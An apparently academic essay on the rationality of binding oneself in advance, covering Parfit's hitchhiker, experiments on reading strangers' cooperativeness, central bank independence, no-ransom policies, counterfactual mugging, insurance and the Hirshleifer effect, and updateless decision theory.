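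Parfit describes a clear case of binding, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one. Handing over the gold would not protect the family, since the robber would have reason to kill them as witnesses. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He reels about the room, begs the robber to go on, and no longer responds to threats or torture. The robber can't force him to open the safe and has less reason to fear that he will note the number of the getaway car, so the robber's best course is to flee.

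Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", since it was rational for the man to take a drug that made him act irrationally. Taking the drug works because the robber can see within seconds what has happened. If the man had still looked normal, the robber would have kept threatening someone who could no longer respond sensibly.

A traveller who knows he is bound to pay can convince a driver who reads faces, even if the driver doesn't know about the binding. Suppose the traveller signed a contract last month that will force him to pay anyone who rescues him. The driver has never heard of the contract, but the traveller remembers it, so he knows he will pay and can honestly say so. Suppose instead that the traveller's brother has secretly arranged for the bank to pay any rescuer from the traveller's account. The traveller still expects to keep his money, and his face will show it. He then loses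 the fare if he gets a lift, but the arrangement hasn't improved his chances of getting one.

The driver's accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the traveller predicts his own conduct. If he is right about his later conduct 90 per cent of the time, and she is right about what he believes 90 per cent of the time, independently of whether he is right, she forecasts his conduct correctly 82 per cent of the time. In 81 per cent of cases neither errs, and in 1 per cent both err and their mistakes cancel out. A reliable binding that he knows about raises his own accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

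### How well people read strangers

Psychologists and economists have tested how well people can judge whether a stranger will cooperate. They often use a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Like the traveller, a player who plans to defect has a motive to look trustworthy first.

In a 1993 experiment, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 people into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The players knew that a game would follow, and could make promises about it that nobody would enforce. If two players both cooperated, they got $2 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were right 11 percentage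 points more often than chance.

"Chance" here was the rate at which predictions and choices would have matched if they had been unrelated. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object that this standard is too low. When most players cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will do better than chance, and the players in the 1993 experiment did not beat this rule.

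For the traveller, both standards matter. If q is the share of players who cooperate, the excess over Frank's measure of chance equals 2q(1 − q) times the gap between a and b. Since 2q(1 − q) is at most one half, an excess of 11 points implies a gap of at least 22. A driver who acted on hunches this good would make binding worth more than $200,000. But if she only wanted to be right as often as possible, and most travellers paid, she would do just as well to ignore her hunches and take everyone, and binding would gain the traveller nothing.

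Later attempts to repeat the experiment mostly support the original finding. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three studies in *We can see inside*. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that he predicts it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means that he cannot tell cooperators from defectors. The ratio was 0.90 in the first study (60 people), 2.19 in the second (84 people) and 4.00 in the third (158 people).

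Pooling these with three earlier experiments, including Frank's, gave a ratio of 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Suppose the driver in the desert takes half of the travellers who will refuse to pay. With a ratio of 2.19, she takes about 69 per cent of those who will pay, and binding is worth about $185,000. With a ratio of 1.34, she takes 57 per cent, and binding is still worth about $72,000. The results varied a good deal from study to study, so the pooled figure is a rough guide to any particular driver.

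People seem to judge others better when they know what they are trying to judge. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. About two thirds of the choices were cooperative, but the students could not predict who would make them. The driver in the desert has an advantage over these students because she can ask the traveller directly about what she needs to know.

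People learn even less from photographs. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, showed 300 people 20 neutral portraits each. Half the portraits were of people who had cooperated in an earlier game. The viewers were right 50.8 per cent of the time, not significantly better than chance. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, likewise found no relation between judgments and actual trustworthiness in two studies, with 131 and 266 students.

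A meta-analysis, *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2021), found modest accuracy overall but concluded that it was unlikely to be of practical use. That is fair for most purposes, but a traveller whose life is worth a thousand times the fare could benefit from a driver who was right 51 per cent of the time. Parfit's motorist needs 75 per cent accuracy, so 51 per cent would not be enough.

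Evolution gives us reason to expect weak signals. Lohse and colleagues explain that if cooperators had an obvious mark, cheats would gain by copying it, so any signs that remain useful should be subtle and hard to imitate. Manson and colleagues add that making a signal harder for cheats to produce may not protect it for long, because any mutation that let them produce it as easily as cooperators do would spread.

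Belot and colleagues tested prediction with more money at stake, using 69 episodes of a Dutch television game show in which two finalists each chose whether to share a prize or grab it. The median prize was €1,683. They showed excerpts to 169 people, mostly students, who estimated how likely each finalist was to share and earned more for accurate estimates. On average, they rated finalists who shared as 7 percentage points more likely to share than finalists who grabbed.

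If a driver's chance of taking a traveller differed by the same 7 points, binding would be worth at least $69,000. But the driver has to decide whether to stop, and a small difference in her credence may not change that decision. Belot and colleagues counted every probability above one half as a prediction of sharing and every lower one as a prediction of grabbing. Only 52 per cent of these predictions were right, no better than chance.

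The viewers also gave too little weight to the finalists' promises. Of the finalists who promised to share without being asked, 73 per cent did so, compared with 28 per cent of those who made no promise. Hearing such a promise raised the viewers' estimates by only about 5 points, and they could not tell true promises from false ones.

They did better when the host directly asked a finalist what he or she would do. Their average estimate rose from 43 to 53 per cent after a true prompted promise, and fell from 56 to 52 after a false one. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the driver's question in the desert, and it suggests the question is worth asking. But the evidence is limited, because only 35 of the 1,672 predictions concerned true promises that the host had prompted.

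In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) tested how well people predict choices on the British show *Golden Balls*, in which finalists split or steal an average prize of over £13,000. People who watched 20 clips of the finalists' last conversation predicted 54.1 per cent of the choices correctly, about what they would have scored by always guessing "split", since 54 per cent of finalists did split. Telling viewers the true choice after each guess did not improve their accuracy, and a group who watched with the sound off did no better than chance.

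A machine-learning program did better, using the finalists' facial expressions, voices and words, along with facts such as the size of the prize. It correctly classified 65.6 per cent of the choices in clips it had not been trained on. If a driver acted on forecasts that were this accurate both for travellers who would pay and for those who would refuse, binding would be worth about $311,000.

But she might not follow its advice. *Golden Balls* viewers who saw the program's verdict before a clip relied on it much more than those who saw it afterwards. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar problem with a program for detecting lies. Given a random liar and a random truth-teller, the program would rate the liar as more likely to be lying 90 per cent of the time, but people who had its advice would do so only 76 per cent of the time.

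The players in these games were free to change their minds until the last moment, and when the observers judged them, some may not have known what they would do. A traveller who knows he is bound already knows what he will do, which may make him easier to read. If the driver can inspect the binding, she does not need to read his face.

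## Why governments with unchanging aims also bind themselves

Most of the millions of people trying to predict what a government will do next need no special skill, unlike the driver in the desert, who has to judge a stranger from his face. They know roughly what the government wants, so they can guess how it will act when the time comes.

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that such guesses are enough to give a government a reason to bind itself. Their planner has one fixed aim, shared by the whole society, and knows the size and timing of each measure's effects. He still achieves less by picking the best measure at each moment than he could by keeping to a suitable rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that this can happen even in a society of identical households. So a government can want to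 bind itself without the change of values that premise 3 rules out, and without any conflict between rulers and ruled.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once houses are standing, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People know the government will do this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees.

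Suppose that living on the plain is worth $20 million more to the households than living elsewhere, that dams would cost taxpayers $50 million, and that floods would otherwise do $80 million of damage. Once the houses are there, the government is right to spend $50 million to prevent $80 million of damage. But society has then spent $50 million for a gain of $20 million. If the government had bound itself never to build dams, the households would have stayed away, because the expected damage exceeded what they would gain from living there, and society would have been $30 million better off.

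The households do not need to be good at prediction. They will build if they are more than 75 per cent sure that dams will follow, and they can be that sure just from knowing that the government dislikes floods.

A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's proof shows where the two points of view part. Let x be what people do first, g what the government does afterwards, and S(x, g) how well off society ends up. People choose x in the light of the g they expect, so if they expect correctly, x = X(g). By the time the later government acts, x is already fixed, and it picks the g for which

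∂S/∂g = 0.

The earlier government can still influence x through what people expect. For it, the best g satisfies

∂S/∂g + (∂S/∂x) × X′(g) = 0.

The two conditions agree only if people do not respond to the policy they expect, or if their response does not affect welfare. The first of these is close to the assumption of Good's theorem that fails in the driver's case.

In Kydland and Prescott's account, the later planner considers every future effect of his decision, and is neither short-sighted nor "stupid or evil". But he ignores how the expectation of that decision affected what people did earlier, because he can no longer change what they did. The same thing happens with patents. Once someone has invented a drug, it is best to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer of them would try to invent one. A tax on the "excessive" profits of oil companies can't undo the drilling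 that earned them, but companies that foresee the tax will drill less. In all these cases, people need only some idea of how officials respond to circumstances, not a perfect prediction of policy.

### Inflation that everyone expects

The best-known application concerns central banks, which control a country's supply of money and so have a large influence on how fast prices rise. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give the bank a loss that it wants to keep as small as possible:

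loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ).

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster and faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. If prices rise after firms and workers have agreed wages expecting steady prices, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Unexpected inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimate that each extra 1 per cent of it would have taken about $10 billion off the American public debt in 1981.

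The bank's loss formula represents the preferences of a typical citizen. Taxes and unemployment benefits leave too few people in work, so the public, like the bank, would welcome the extra jobs.

Let a = 1 and b = 2, and suppose first that the bank is free to choose. When it acts, people have already formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. The loss is smallest where its slope with respect to π is zero, which means π − 2 = 0, so the bank chooses inflation of 2 whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 2, nobody is surprised, and the loss is ½ × 2² = 2.

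If the bank has bound itself and everyone knows it, expected inflation equals actual inflation, so the second term disappears and the loss is ½π². The bank does best to bind itself to inflation of 0, which gives a loss of 0. Employment is no lower than it would be if the bank were unbound, because inflation that everyone has foreseen creates no extra jobs.

| | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
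|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bank chooses 2 | −2 | 2 |

The bank does best if it promises 0, everyone believes it, and it then chooses 2, for a loss of −2. Whichever column the bank is in, choosing 2 lowers its loss by 2, just as taking both of Newcomb's boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque one contains. The public can see this, so it does not believe a bare promise.

Barro and Gordon assume that people forecast correctly on average, but the bank has a reason to bind itself even if they forecast badly. Suppose that expected inflation moves only a fraction k of the way from zero to the rate the bank will actually choose. A free bank still chooses 2. If it can bind itself before people form their expectations, the best rate to commit to is 2(1 − k), which reduces its loss by 2k² compared with staying free. If k is 1, the reduction is 2, as in the table. If k is a half,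 the best rate is 1 and the bank gains 0.5. If k is a tenth, it gains only 0.02. The gain is zero only if expectations don't respond to the bank's behaviour at all. Binding itself to zero inflation is better than staying free only if k is above a half.

A rule can also let policy respond to new information. Suppose that b, the value of a surprise, will turn out to be either 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that people must form their expectations before anyone knows which. Barro and Gordon's ideal rule sets inflation at 1 if b is 3 and at −1 if b is 1. People expect 0 on average, and the expected loss is −0.5, compared with 0 under a rule of constant zero inflation and 1.5 for a bank with no rule. When b is 1, the rule makes the bank cause a recession that does no good that year, but this keeps average expected inflation at 0 and so allows a helpful surprise when b is 3. Once the bank knew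 that b was 1, it would prefer to break the rule and avoid the recession.

### What happened when governments let go of the money supply

Many governments have handed the decision about inflation to a central bank that politicians cannot direct, though few have fixed the rate by law. Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that governments choose a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker who acts as if a were 4 would choose inflation of 0.5, and the public's loss would fall from 2 to 0.125.

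Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared average inflation in sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. There was little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment. These results fit Barro and Gordon's claim that a central bank not bound in advance produces more inflation with no benefit in return.

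It is hard to tell what caused what from sixteen countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the underlying one. A public that hates inflation might both demand an independent bank and punish any government that let prices rise. The report also questions how researchers turned legal provisions into scores, and notes that the data mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks perform very differently.

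Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, address some of these objections by following countries over time. They use an index that rates, from 0 to 1, how independent each country's law makes its central bank. Their main estimates use 5,141 yearly observations from 134 countries and control for past inflation and lasting differences between countries. They estimate that a move from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index eventually lowers annual inflation by about 7.6 percentage points, with most of the effect taking about ten years to appear. The estimated reduction is 3.7 points for advanced economies and 10.2 for developing ones. They got similar results when they predicted each country's index score from its own past laws, its neighbours' laws and its recent dealings with the International Monetary Fund, which reduces the risk that the results reflect inflation driving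 the reforms.

Ministers can undermine a central bank even when the law protects its independence. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, used news reports to judge which of 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 were politically motivated. After a political change was announced, interest rates fell, inflation and expected inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a while. Long-term inflation expectations were further above target in countries where political changes were common, but had no such relationship with the index of legal independence. It is therefore doubtful that a statute binds anyone by itself. However, most of the political changes came from a handful of countries, and classifying them took considerable judgment.

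Some of the new governors also had unorthodox views about monetary policy, so their appointments changed the bank's outlook as well as its independence. Long-term inflation expectations rose only after these unorthodox appointments, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years. When the political appointee was orthodox, long-term expectations did not change, although inflation still rose in the short run. The orthodox cases are a closer test of what happens when a commitment weakens but aims stay the same, and they suggest a smaller effect.

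None of these studies can establish that a government's aims held steady. A minister facing an election may care more about jobs this year than he did last year, and an independent bank would restrain him too. There is good evidence that restraining politicians lowers inflation, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from Barro and Gordon's mechanism. Governments have nevertheless kept adopting such restraints. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites one count of 35 reforms since 2016 that increased central banks' independence and only 7 that reduced it.

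### Refusing to pay ransom

Thomas Schelling, whose armed-robbery case Parfit borrowed, observed that a bargainer can gain by giving up the power to make concessions. He also noted that a promise burdens its maker when it works, since he then has to keep it, while a threat burdens its maker when it fails. The traveller pays his fare only after the driver has rescued him. A government that vows never to pay ransom loses nothing if the vow deters kidnappers, but may lose a citizen if it does not.

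The American policy began with such a loss. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts how the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum in March 1973 and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official within hours.

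Refusing to pay a ransom can't prevent a kidnapping that has already happened. It can only influence people who are still deciding whether to attempt one. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) describes a model by Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler in which terrorists weigh their chances of capturing a hostage and of getting concessions, and attack if the expected payoff is positive. Suppose that an attempt costs them 2, that half of all attempts succeed, and that a ransom is worth 10. They will try if they think the government is more than 40 per cent likely to pay. But if the publicity from holding a hostage is worth another 5, they will try even if they are certain that the government won't pay. In that case, a vow never to pay doesn't deter them and only makes things worse for the hostages.

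Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that concessions encourage kidnapping. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. They used a statistical model to estimate when the underlying rate of kidnappings shifted and how it responded to the terrorists' earlier successes in negotiation. Such successes led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler puts the effect at roughly one new hostage for each one that a government buys back.

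Jenkins, who has studied and worked on kidnappings since the early 1970s, is not convinced that refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, including 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, so the 1973 policy produced no obvious drop. Americans and Britons, whose governments refuse most firmly, top the list of nationalities. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also finds no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken since 2001. Those taken included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons.

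These totals do not refute Brandt and colleagues. They are not adjusted for how many Americans live and work in dangerous places, and there might have been more kidnappings if Washington had paid. But Jenkins also explains why the vow may have little influence. Many kidnappers have never heard of it, do not believe it, or want something other than the government's money. In war zones, gangs often seize whomever they can and find out the nationality later. A government has no reason to bind itself against kidnappers whose choices don't depend on its vow, just as the traveller has none if the driver takes everyone.

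Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers than that refusing discourages them. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969. The next year, kidnappers got 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Paying could encourage kidnappers even if refusing does little to discourage them, because a payment is news everywhere, whereas few people notice a refusal. The groups that Brandt and colleagues compared also differed less in practice than in reputation. According to Jenkins's account of their data, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of American cases after 2001, and in 23.8 per cent of cases from the ten countries known for paying.

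Even if refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnapping, it may not save lives. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, in which jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. If refusal kept the number of hostages at 100 and paying raised it to 187, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, those death rates would mean 47 deaths under refusal and about 22 under paying. For the deaths to be equal, refusal would have to prevent about three in four kidnappings.

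That comparison makes refusing to pay look worse than it is, because jihadists have other reasons for killing Americans. It also leaves out the 87 extra people in captivity and whatever the kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins himself thinks the policy may be worth keeping to deny them funds. But the case for binding oneself against kidnappers depends on how strongly they respond to the commitment, and the evidence on that is much weaker than the evidence on central banks.

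### When reputation does the work of binding

A central bank sets policy year after year, so if it breaks its word this year, it can lose the public's trust next year. Barro and Gordon work out how far this threat can replace binding. They suppose that if the bank breaks its promise, people expect the free bank's inflation of 2 for one year and then trust it again. Let q, a number below 1, be the value to the bank today of avoiding one unit of loss next year.

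If people trust a promise of zero inflation, the bank gains 2 this year by breaking it. Next year it loses 2 instead of 0, which it counts today as a loss of only 2q. Since q is below 1, the bank breaks the promise, and people who understand this never believe the promise.

A less ambitious promise can survive. If the bank has promised inflation of r, breaking its word gains it ½(2 − r)² now and costs it q × ½(4 − r²) in today's terms. The lowest rate at which it has no reason to cheat is

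r = 2(1 − q) / (1 + q).

If q is 0.9, the bank can credibly promise inflation of about 0.11, with a yearly loss of less than 0.01. If q is 0.5, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 0.67, with a loss of 0.22. In a war, when the present matters far more than next year, its promises do little to lower inflation. The bank could credibly promise lower inflation if people remembered broken promises for longer. If one broken promise destroyed trust for ever, the bank would keep to zero inflation for any q of at least 0.5. But Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way of telling how long people will stay suspicious.

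A bank with a reputation to protect keeps its promise because that is its best choice once it considers next year, so its earlier self has no need to overrule its later one. Binding works differently, because a bound bank might want to break its promise but be unable to.

The mechanism works only if other people find out what the bank did. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon, while publicly refusing all concessions. Jenkins notes that as some hostages were released, kidnappers took others, so they still had people to trade. People can also suspect a government that has kept its word. When a group in Syria freed an American journalist in 2014 after talks with Qatar, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom, but many people assumed there had been one.

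The bank must also expect to need people's trust later. If everyone knows which year is the last, the bank will cheat in that year because it has no later trust to lose. People will therefore expect inflation of 2 in the last year whatever the bank does the year before, so it has no reason to behave in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Barro and Gordon avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows when the game will end. They add that trust can survive even a known last year if people are unsure what the policymaker wants.

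The traveller at the cash machine has no further dealings to protect, so he is in the position of a government in its last year from the start. If refusing to pay gave him even about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing another rescue like this one, the expected loss would exceed the $1,000 fare, and he would pay out of self-interest. The example must exclude even that small a chance, because otherwise the traveller could sincerely promise to pay.

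## When the payment benefits only a world that did not come about

The traveller at the cash machine pays for a rescue he has already had. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov describes a case where the person who pays gets nothing in return.

A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100, which he may refuse to pay. If it lands tails, she works out whether he would have paid on heads and, if so, gives him $1,000. She makes the offer only once, and nobody else will ever hear of it. The problem is called counterfactual mugging because on heads a stranger asks for money and offers nothing in return, and on tails the prize depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed heads. In Nesov's own version, the prize is $10,000 and the predictor asks for money on tails.

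### What binding is worth before the toss

Suppose that the agent hears about the game before the toss and that the predictor is always right. If he stays free, he will refuse on heads, since handing over $100 would gain him nothing. The predictor will know this, so he will get nothing on tails either. If he binds himself to pay on heads, he can expect

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450.

He should therefore be willing to pay up to $450 for a way to bind himself. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if he refuses to pay the predictor. If the coin lands heads, he then has to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend signing before the toss. Under both theories, an agent who has not signed should keep his money on heads, because by then he is certain he will not get the prize.

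The predictor may also make mistakes. Let p be the probability that she is right about the agent, whether or not he would pay. If he is bound, he expects

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × p × $1,000 = $500p − $50.

If he is free, he gets the prize only when the coin lands tails and she misjudges him, so he expects

0.5 × (1 − p) × $1,000 = $500 − $500p.

Binding is better when p is above 0.55. The traveller's threshold was only 0.50025 because his fare was a thousandth of what the rescue was worth to him, while the payment here is a tenth of the prize. With Nesov's larger prize, the threshold falls to 0.505.

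A weak predictor therefore makes binding much less worthwhile here than in the desert, where a gap of only 7 percentage points between a payer's and a refuser's chances of a lift made binding worth at least $69,000. In the coin game, the same gap in their chances of getting the prize would be worth $35 on average, which is less than the $50 the bound agent expects to pay.

With a perfect driver, every traveller who is bound to pay ends up better off. Even with a perfect predictor, though, half of all bound agents end up worse off, because their coin lands heads and they have to pay. They are like people who made a good bet and lost.

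### How one act affects both outcomes

In the driver case, Good's proof failed because the traveller's plan changed his chance of reaching town. Here the coin is fair whatever the agent intends, so the chances are fixed. But the proof also requires that the payoff after each finding depend only on what the agent does after that finding, and this condition fails here.

Let x be what he would do on heads, H(x) what he gets if the coin lands heads, and T(x) what he gets if it lands tails. Before the toss, his plan is worth

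0.5 × H(x) + 0.5 × T(x).

In Good's proof, the agent can maximize each term separately. Here he can't, because the same x appears in both. Refusing raises H from −$100 to $0 but lowers T from $1,000 to $0. A later self who has seen heads gives all his weight to H, so he refuses, even though his choice also affects the payoff after tails.

The game does not need a predictor with unusual powers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Suppose the two are equally likely. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she has a low card, she would like to show it, because p would then be 0 and she would lose nothing. But if Bob knows she always shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50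 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half, and she loses 25 cents every time.

Before the draw, Alice would therefore like to bind herself to hide low cards, although she will regret it if she draws one. Governments accept a similar disadvantage when they refuse to confirm or deny anything about their spies. Denying a false story would do no harm in itself, but people could then infer that a story was true when the government didn't deny it.

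### Why this does not require caring about unreal worlds

If the coin lands heads, the bound agent gives up $100 in the real world, and only a version of himself who doesn't exist could have gained. This may seem to violate premise 2, that he cares only about the real world.

But when he signs the contract, he does not know that the coin will land heads. He is certain that there is one real world, and he thinks there is an even chance that he gets $1,000 in it. The prize counts in his calculation because he may actually receive it.

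One way to check this is to see what happens to the wish as he gets evidence about the coin. Suppose that it has landed under a cup and that the predictor has not yet judged him. If his credence in heads is h, binding is worth

−$100 × h + $1,000 × (1 − h) = $1,000 − $1,100h,

which is positive only if h is below 10/11, or about 0.91. If a glimpse of the coin makes him 95 per cent sure of heads, he no longer wants to be bound. Someone who cared equally about both worlds, whichever was real, would still want it.

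The value of binding doesn't depend on whether the coin could have landed differently. Nesov adds a postscript in which the coin is deterministic, so that even if reality contains many branching worlds, it lands the same way in nearly all of them. The agent's credence is still one half, because before the toss he doesn't know how the coin will land.

The earlier and later selves therefore both satisfy premises 1 and 2. The earlier self counts the prize at half its value because he may get it, while the later self gives it no value because he knows he won't.

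### Insurance before a test result

People make similar arrangements when they buy insurance. Suppose that someone with savings of 100 is waiting for the result of a medical test. There is an even chance that he will need treatment that costs all 100. His utility is the square root of his wealth, so losing his last 50 would hurt him more than losing his first 50. Without insurance, his expected utility is

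0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5.

Fairly priced insurance costs him 50 now and covers the treatment if he needs it. If he buys it, he has 50 left either way, and his utility is √50, or about 7.07.

If he gets a good result before buying the policy, he will not want it, because keeping his 100 gives him a utility of 10. If he gets a bad result, he will want it, but no insurer who knows the result will sell it to him for 50. So if the result comes out before he can sign, his expected utility is back to 5. He would pay up to 25 to delay the news until he had signed, since that would leave him with 25, which also gives him a utility of 5.

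Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that the same can be true of a whole community. In his model, people trade claims to corn that pay out only in particular states of the world. A community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to announce the true state before trading began, because the news would prevent them from insuring one another. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. The news does no such harm after people have traded. If it also helps them decide what to produce, they must weigh that benefit against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) similarly finds that public information helps people prepare for shocks individually but makes it harder to share the risk, so even free and accurate information can leave society worse off.

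The harm in the insurance example comes from the insurer's knowing the result. If the man learned it secretly and could still buy the policy for 50, he would buy it only if he was going to need treatment. His expected utility would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 8.54, which is higher than if he insured without knowing. The insurer would lose 25 on average, and would stop selling at that price if he suspected that the man knew.

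A man who buys the policy and then gets a good result has spent 50 on protection he didn't need. We wouldn't say he bought it out of concern for an unreal world in which he was ill. He may want his premium back, but the contract holds him to an exchange he was right to want beforehand. In the coin game, the predictor's judgement serves the same purpose as the contract by linking what the player pays in one outcome to what he receives in the other.

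Insurance at a fair price appeals to him because it removes a risk, though it gains him no money on average. Binding himself in the coin game adds a risk, which he accepts because the odds are so good.

### When the coin is a digit of π

Hirshleifer distinguished between facts that time will reveal, such as tomorrow's weather, and facts that somebody has to work out, such as the millionth digit of π. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a fact of the second kind. The predictor asks for money if the 10,000th decimal digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, she gives the prize to an agent who would have paid had it been even.

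The digit is 8, but someone who has not worked it out can reasonably give even and odd a credence of one half each. With the earlier stakes, binding is again worth $450 to him. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) supports this with the example of an AI that has to write its own successor. The AI does not have time to calculate a digit of π, but its successor will. The AI only has to decide whether the successor will pay if asked. This amounts to choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits of π at all, it should want its successor to pay.

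The earlier self cares about the real world, and as far as he can tell, the digit there may be odd. A world in which this digit is odd is impossible, which may make the complaint about unreal worlds seem stronger here, but he does not know which of the two worlds is the impossible one.

The predictor's task is harder with a digit than with a coin. If the digit is odd, she must judge what the agent would do after checking it and finding that it was even, which no correct calculation could show. Dai argued in the comments on Nesov's second post that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if the digit were even, although there is one to what he would do if somebody told him it was. Nesov proposed treating the agent as a program, replacing the result of its calculation with "even", and seeing what the rest of the program does. The researcher Martín Soto, in a passage quoted in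 *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, objects that we have no principled way to identify which part of an agent's thinking is the calculation.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests comparing proof lengths instead. The predictor would count the agent as a payer if "the digit is even, so he pays" has a shorter proof than "the digit is even, so he refuses". Another commenter asks why an agent should lose the prize just because the digit has a very short proof.

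These difficulties matter much less if the agent is bound. A contract that makes him pay whenever the predictor asks applies no matter what he calculates, so the predictor only has to read the contract to know that he will pay. A mathematical coin therefore does not in itself undermine the wish to bind, as long as somebody was uncertain about its outcome beforehand.

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Dai asks how much ignorance we may assume. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Because the millionth digit of π is odd, the paperclip-lover controls a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple-lover would have controlled a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple-lover now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap control before they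 knew the digit.

If the paperclip-lover once didn't know the digit, it would have wanted at that time to bind itself to swap, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. But in Dai's story it wakes up to find the digit already settled. Dai asks what deal it would have made if it had not known that the first digit of π is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2, which anyone who can understand the offer already knows.

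### When no earlier self wanted the binding

Nesov's original agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed. His earlier self was uncertain about the coin but had no reason to think about it. A commenter on Nesov's post gives an everyday version. A lottery van comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own $100, and it loses. The commenter asks whether you should repay him. Those who answered thought so, but others pointed out that you might also want to repay him to keep up the friendship, or so that he would do the same again.

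Someone can prepare for offers like this without knowing what they will be. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), an essay on reasons to act as updateless decision theory recommends, describes a general commitment to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to, had one known about the problem in time. But people may not be able to say what such a commitment requires in situations they have never imagined. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

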